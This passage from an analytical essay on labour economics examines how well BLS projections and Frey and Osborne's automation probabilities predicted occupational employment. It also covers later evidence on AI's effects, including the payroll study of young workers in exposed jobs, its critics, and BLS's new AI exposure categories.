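The Bureau also overestimated total employment growth by 3.5 points, which accounts for some of the optimism. Subtracting 3.5 points from every projection still leaves 15 of the 26 too high.

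Nine occupations shrank by more than 1 percent, and the Bureau had been too optimistic about all nine. It had projected that they would gain a total of 106,000 jobs, but they lost 591,000. This comparison is somewhat unfair because almost any set of forecasts will look too high for the occupations that turn out to do worst. The six occupations that the Bureau expected to shrink provide a fairer check. It projected an average fall of 4 percent for them, and the actual average fall was 14 percent, even though two of the six grew.

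The Bureau underestimated large gains as well. Its projections for the 26 occupations ranged from −11 to 30 percent, while the actual changes ranged from −51 to 49 percent. The 2019–29 projections for Handel's occupations again cover a narrow range, from −14 to 20 percent, so they are likely to underestimate large changes too.

In its *Employment Projections* release for 2025–35, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) advises readers to focus on the direction and relative size of changes rather than exact values. But even the projected direction was right for only 16 of the 26 occupations in 2008–18, although employment hardly changed in two of the other ten, maids and groundskeepers.

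Machovec and colleagues describe how the Bureau's economists foresaw that digital cameras would reduce the number of photographic process workers, although no decline had yet appeared in the data. But the economists underestimated the decline. They projected a fall of 23.6 percent between 2004 and 2014, and the number fell by two-thirds, from 86,300 to 28,800.

Handel's conclusion therefore holds, at most, for the combined total. He nearly admits this when he discusses programmers, telemarketers, journalists and ticket agents individually, saying each time that the projection to 2029 may be too mild.

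### Employment since 2019

Several of the 2019–29 projections already look wrong. The figures below all come from the projections database:

| Jobs, in thousands | 2019 | Projected for 2029 | Latest available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers | 2,030 | 2,061 | over 2,200 (2023) |
| Lawyers | 814 | 846 | 859 (2023) |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 338 | 373 | 366 (2023) |
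| Interpreters and translators | 77 | 93 | 74 (2025) |
| Computer programmers | 214 | 194 | 121 (2024) |
| Customer service representatives | 3,019 | 2,960 | 2,666 (2025) |

By 2023 there were already more truck drivers and lawyers than the Bureau had projected for 2029. By contrast, programmers held 121,200 jobs in 2024, 43 percent fewer than in 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers*. The Bureau had projected a 9.4 percent decline between 2019 and 2029. It expected a further decline of only 6 percent between 2024 and 2034.

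Interpreters and translators had been one of the strongest counterexamples to the automation thesis because their employment grew 49.4 percent in 2008–18 despite the spread of machine translation, but that growth has stopped. Slator, a news site for the language industry, reported the Bureau of Labor Statistics' estimate of 78,300 jobs in 2023, and the Bureau's *Interpreters and Translators* gives 73,900 for 2025. The Bureau now expects 75,400 in 2035, far below the 92,900 it once projected for 2029.

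According to the study, AI is making translators more efficient, but computers still can't match human translators in most cases. The study cites no test of this. It attributes expected demand to a diverse population, globalisation and video services for sign language users. The occupation includes both people who translate documents and people who interpret in courts and hospitals, so a small overall decline could hide a much larger one in written translation.

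The reversal was sharpest for customer service representatives. Their number grew by 32 percent between 2008 and 2018, even as companies introduced automated phone systems and moved call centres abroad. It then fell by 11.7 percent between 2019 and 2025, compared with a projected decline of 2 percent for the whole decade. The occupation lost about 130,000 jobs, or 4.8 percent, in the year to May 2025, according to the OEWS. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) ranked it first for losses among occupations that the Bureau had identified as exposed to AI.

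These figures do not show how much of the loss is due to generative AI. The period since 2019 includes the pandemic, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives* also cites self-service systems, social media and mobile apps, all of which are older than today's chatbots. The Bureau expects these systems to take over more tasks gradually, and projects that employment will fall 5 percent between 2025 and 2035, a much slower decline than the average of about 2 percent a year since 2019. At that earlier rate, the occupation would lose roughly 500,000 jobs by 2035 instead of the projected 141,800.

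## Other tests of the predictions and the evidence since generative AI

Handel's list is too short and too unrepresentative to test the probabilities that Frey and Osborne calculated. Coelli and Borland tested them directly by comparing them with employment growth between 2013 and 2018 in 701 of the 702 occupations. They left out hunters and trappers, for whom the Bureau of Labor Statistics has no employment figures.

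Coelli and Borland asked whether occupations with high automation probabilities had grown more slowly than the rest, not whether the jobs had disappeared, because Frey and Osborne had estimated only what machines could do. This tests how well the probabilities rank occupations, whereas Handel tested the size of the losses. A ranking can be good even if no jobs are lost. If every high-risk occupation grew by 5 percent and every other occupation by 15 percent, the ranking would be excellent, but a forecast of mass job loss would still be wrong.

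Employment in the high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4 percent over the five years, compared with 10.9 percent in the others. A gap of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.15). The exact probabilities predicted growth better than the high-risk cutoff did. On average, growth was 6.6 percentage points lower for an occupation with a probability of 1 than for one with a probability of 0, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006). But the probabilities accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in growth.

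Coelli and Borland then sorted the occupations into four types, according to whether the work is routine and whether it is mainly mental or manual. Among occupations of the same type, the difference of 6.6 points shrank to 2.7 and was no longer statistically significant. The growth of the four types shows why:

| Type of work | Share of 2013 jobs at high risk | Growth in jobs, 2013–18 |
|---|---|---|
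| Non-routine mental (managers, professionals, technicians) | 12% | 12.1% |
| Routine mental (office and sales workers) | 81% | 1.4% |
| Routine manual (production workers, machine operators) | 61% | 11.1% |
| Non-routine manual (food, cleaning, protective and personal services) | 49% | 12.2% |

Frey and Osborne had rated most office and sales jobs as high risk, and employment in those jobs barely grew. Economists who studied routine work had already expected this slow growth. The probabilities were poor predictors for production work, where 61 percent of jobs were rated high risk but employment grew almost as fast as it did for professionals.

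Coelli and Borland conclude that the older classification is a much better basis for forecasting. That seems too strong, because the older theory also predicted that routine manual work would do badly, and only one of its two routine groups grew slowly. The estimated difference of 2.7 points is also imprecise, since the data are compatible with a true difference of about 8 points or with none.

The original labels may be one reason for the weak results. Frey and Osborne described skilled handling of objects as a barrier to automation, yet their probabilities tend to be higher for jobs that need manual dexterity. Coelli and Borland found that employment grew about 6 points less in the jobs that need the least skilled handling than in those that need a moderate amount. This is roughly what the theory of bottlenecks implies, but the opposite of what the probabilities implied. The evidence is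 thin, though, because jobs that need the most skilled handling didn't grow fastest.

In a 2026 article in the journal *Labour*, Handel compared the prediction of mass job loss and the Bureau's projections with employment data for 2010–23. He concluded that the evidence strongly supports the Bureau's picture of gradual change. He found little sign of mass displacement, or of any break with earlier trends that technology might have caused.

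This is a stronger test than the one in his 2022 article, which had actual figures only up to 2018. But 2010 was close to the low point of the job market after the recession, so almost any comparison starting there will show healthy growth. The data also end in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT. And the Bureau's projections can easily be more accurate than a forecast of mass job loss and still be far off for individual occupations, as they were for 2008–18.

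### Results up to 2024

Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, extended the comparison to 2024. They matched 70 occupations with Frey and Osborne's probabilities and averaged the changes in employment since 2019. On average, employment fell by 3 percent in high-risk occupations and 6 percent in moderate-risk occupations, and grew by 8 percent in low-risk occupations.

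The low-risk group did best, as expected if the ranking is accurate, but the moderate-risk group did worse than the high-risk group. That reversal depends on one occupation, fashion and other models, which Frey and Osborne gave a probability of 0.98 and whose employment rose by 131 percent. Without models, the high-risk average would also be about −6 percent. The averages weight every occupation equally, so prosthodontists, a small dental specialty that grew by 55 percent, count as much as customer service representatives.

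The choice of occupations is a bigger limitation. All 70 come from the two ends of a ranking by Microsoft researchers, who used conversations with the company's Copilot assistant to estimate how useful AI is for each occupation's work. Cashiers and bookkeepers, for example, are missing because they are at neither end.

Broady and colleagues also compared the two ends of the ranking. Employment in the 38 occupations where AI is most applicable rose 4 percent, from about 8.3 million jobs to 8.6 million, while employment in the 35 where it is least applicable fell 1.3 percent. These are changes in total jobs, so larger occupations count for more, unlike in the averages above.

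Broady and colleagues suggest that AI may have helped workers in the exposed occupations more than it replaced them. The figures support this only weakly, because the period includes the pandemic and ends only about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. Employment in the most exposed group also fell slightly in the final year.

### Occupations the Bureau flagged

In November 2024 the Bureau listed 18 occupations in which it thought it reasonable to expect an effect from AI. Together they had about 10 million jobs. Bloomberg Tax reported that their employment fell by 0.2 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 percent. The Bureau chose the occupations before it had these figures, so this is a fairer test than picking out declining jobs afterwards.

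The list includes four kinds of secretaries, as well as procurement clerks and models, according to Gizmodo's *American Jobs With AI Exposure Really Are Starting to Disappear, Data Show*. Employment of one kind, medical secretaries, is growing quickly along with health care. Employment in the other 17 occupations fell by 1.6 percent for the second year in a row, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses in roles exposed to AI*, a reprint of the Bloomberg story.

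Dropping medical secretaries, the one occupation that did well, is a little selective, since the Bureau had listed them for the same reason as the rest. They are a good example of demand outweighing whatever labour the software saves. Even without them, a loss of 1.6 percent a year would come to about 15 percent over a decade, well short of the 25 percent that Handel treated as a steep decline.

A few of the occupations are shrinking much faster. The number of credit authorizers, checkers and clerks fell by 26.2 percent between May 2022 and May 2025, which already exceeds Handel's ten-year threshold. The number of broadcast announcers and radio disc jockeys fell by 20.8 percent. The figures don't separate AI from other causes, and the Bureau warned that its list was neither exhaustive nor definitive.

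### Young workers in exposed jobs

Erik Brynjolfsson, whose book with Andrew McAfee supplied some of Handel's examples, has since looked for early effects of AI in payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, which runs payrolls for many US employers. Their August 2026 version follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month up to June 2026. They divided occupations into fifths by how much language models could speed up the work, then compared employment by age.

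Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. If it had grown as fast in the exposed occupations as in the rest, they would have had 110 young workers at the end for every 100 at the start, instead of 89. That is a shortfall of 19 percent (21 ÷ 110), up from 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

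A change like this barely shows in occupation totals, because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the workers. In an occupation of 1,000 people with 80 in that age group, a 19 percent shortfall is about 15 people, or 1.5 percent of the total. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth grew about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample.

The shortfall also stays out of the totals because it came from reduced hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, while young workers were leaving those jobs at a lower rate than before. When a firm stops recruiting beginners, its existing staff remain and the occupation shrinks only as they leave, so Handel's method could miss such a change for years.

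In *Looking for the Ladder*, a response to an earlier version of the study, Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) make the most detailed case against blaming AI. Their main objection is that job postings in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT appeared.

Almost half of the decline in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI did not release its business version of ChatGPT, with the privacy assurances companies want, until that August. In late 2023, fewer than 10 percent of large firms told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

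Iscenko and Curto Millet blame interest rates instead. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, just as postings started to fall. Exposed occupations are concentrated in information, finance and professional services, which the two economists consider especially sensitive to borrowing costs. They also found that postings for junior jobs had fallen no faster than postings for senior ones.

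They add that a narrow age band exaggerates any slowdown in hiring. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and for a year it hires nobody and dismisses nobody. It then has no 22-year-olds, so its 22–25 group has shrunk by a quarter, while the older groups are the same size. The warning is fair, but the example also shows a weakness of using total employment, which falls by only about 2 percent even though hiring has stopped.

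Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that interest rates affect employment in general but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more. In the August version, they adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and the gap between the most and least exposed fifths stayed at 18 percentage points. This check is limited because the sensitivity measure comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods.

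The later data are stronger evidence against the critique. The gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked, although the effect of the 2022 rate increases should have faded. The critique is therefore more convincing for 2022 and 2023 than for the years since.

Some evidence points to AI in particular. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell in the first group, with no similar decline in the second. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern.

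Education is a harder problem for the study. Exposed occupations employ many more graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for this, the gap fell from 18 points to 9 and was only marginally significant. If something else has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the 18-point gap includes harm that AI didn't cause. But if AI mainly replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at college, adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't tell which is right, and they present their results as descriptive facts rather than estimates of what AI caused.

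In national data from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap was about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13 points in the payroll records. For professional, information and financial services, the two sources show similar gaps of 21 and 23 points. The decline in beginners' jobs is therefore fairly well established in white-collar industries, but its size across the economy is uncertain.

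Studies of firms that adopt AI have produced conflicting results on entry-level employment. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite in support of their own results, found that fewer people were entering junior jobs. Kharazian and colleagues looked at firms' first two years of using AI and found that those using it intensively increased their entry-level staff by 12 percent, according to *New Evidence Contradicts Myth that AI Is Destroying Jobs* (2026) by ITIF, a think tank that wants faster AI adoption. But growing firms may be more willing to spend on AI, and they could be growing by taking business from competitors.

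Iscenko and Curto Millet also cite research by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that in Denmark AI had no effect on individuals' earnings or hours and did not cause the decline in young workers' employment. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes the evidence as inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups as premature.

### How the Bureau now treats AI

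The Bureau treats AI in its projections much as it treats any other technology. Machovec and colleagues write that the Bureau's methods "are not designed to capture extremely rapid technological change". The Bureau assumes that technology will keep changing at about its past pace and that the effects on employment will usually be gradual. Its economists thought the effects of much of generative AI were too uncertain in timing and scale to build into the model.

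The Bureau did adjust its 2023–33 projections for some occupations. Insurers already photograph damaged property with drones, and AI can turn the photographs into a first estimate of the payout. The Bureau therefore projected that employment would fall 4.4 percent among claims adjusters, examiners and investigators, and 9.2 percent among appraisers of car damage.

The bureau projected employment growth of 17.9 percent for software developers, even though AI suits their work well. The economists reasoned that higher productivity could make software cheaper and increase demand for it, and that firms would need developers to build and maintain AI systems. They accepted that the productivity gains might outweigh the extra demand, but saw no clear evidence that they would. Requiring such evidence favours a projection of growth, because there was no clear evidence of how much demand would rise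 either. They were working with information from June 2024.

The Bureau projects that total employment will grow by 3.5 percent from 2025 to 2035. This figure is very weak evidence about AI's effects, because the model assumes full employment.

The Bureau issued a separate guide to AI alongside these projections in August 2026. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* places each of 831 detailed occupations in one of four categories: low, moderate, high or very high. It combines five outside measures, of which three are theoretical and two use records of what people do with AI:

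| Measure | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Whether ten uses of AI relate to the abilities a job needs, according to survey respondents |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes, according to experts and GPT-4 |
| Eisfeldt and colleagues | The same question, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge |
| Anthropic | How much people use Claude for an occupation's tasks, with more weight on handing tasks over |
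| Microsoft | How widely and successfully people use Copilot for an occupation's activities |

The measures use different scales, so the Bureau converts each score into a rank between 0 and 1. It then takes the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two based on use. An occupation with theoretical ranks of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 gets 0.8, and one with usage ranks of 0.7 and 0.5 gets 0.6. A clustering algorithm then groups occupations with similar pairs of medians into the four categories. Some measures don't cover every occupation, so the Bureau estimates the missing ranks for 75 occupations.

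BLS states that its categories are not forecasts of employment or wages, or estimates of how likely employers are to adopt AI or replace workers. Frey and Osborne were less consistent about what their probabilities meant. The BLS categories don't distinguish between AI that does a worker's tasks and AI that helps the worker do them, which was the distinction that mattered most for young workers in the payroll study.

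The theoretical measures also describe AI as it was in mid-2023 at the latest, and the two based on use may mostly reflect early adopters. The categories only compare occupations with one another, a limit that better data would not remove. If AI became able to do twice as much of the work in every occupation, each occupation would keep the same rank and category.
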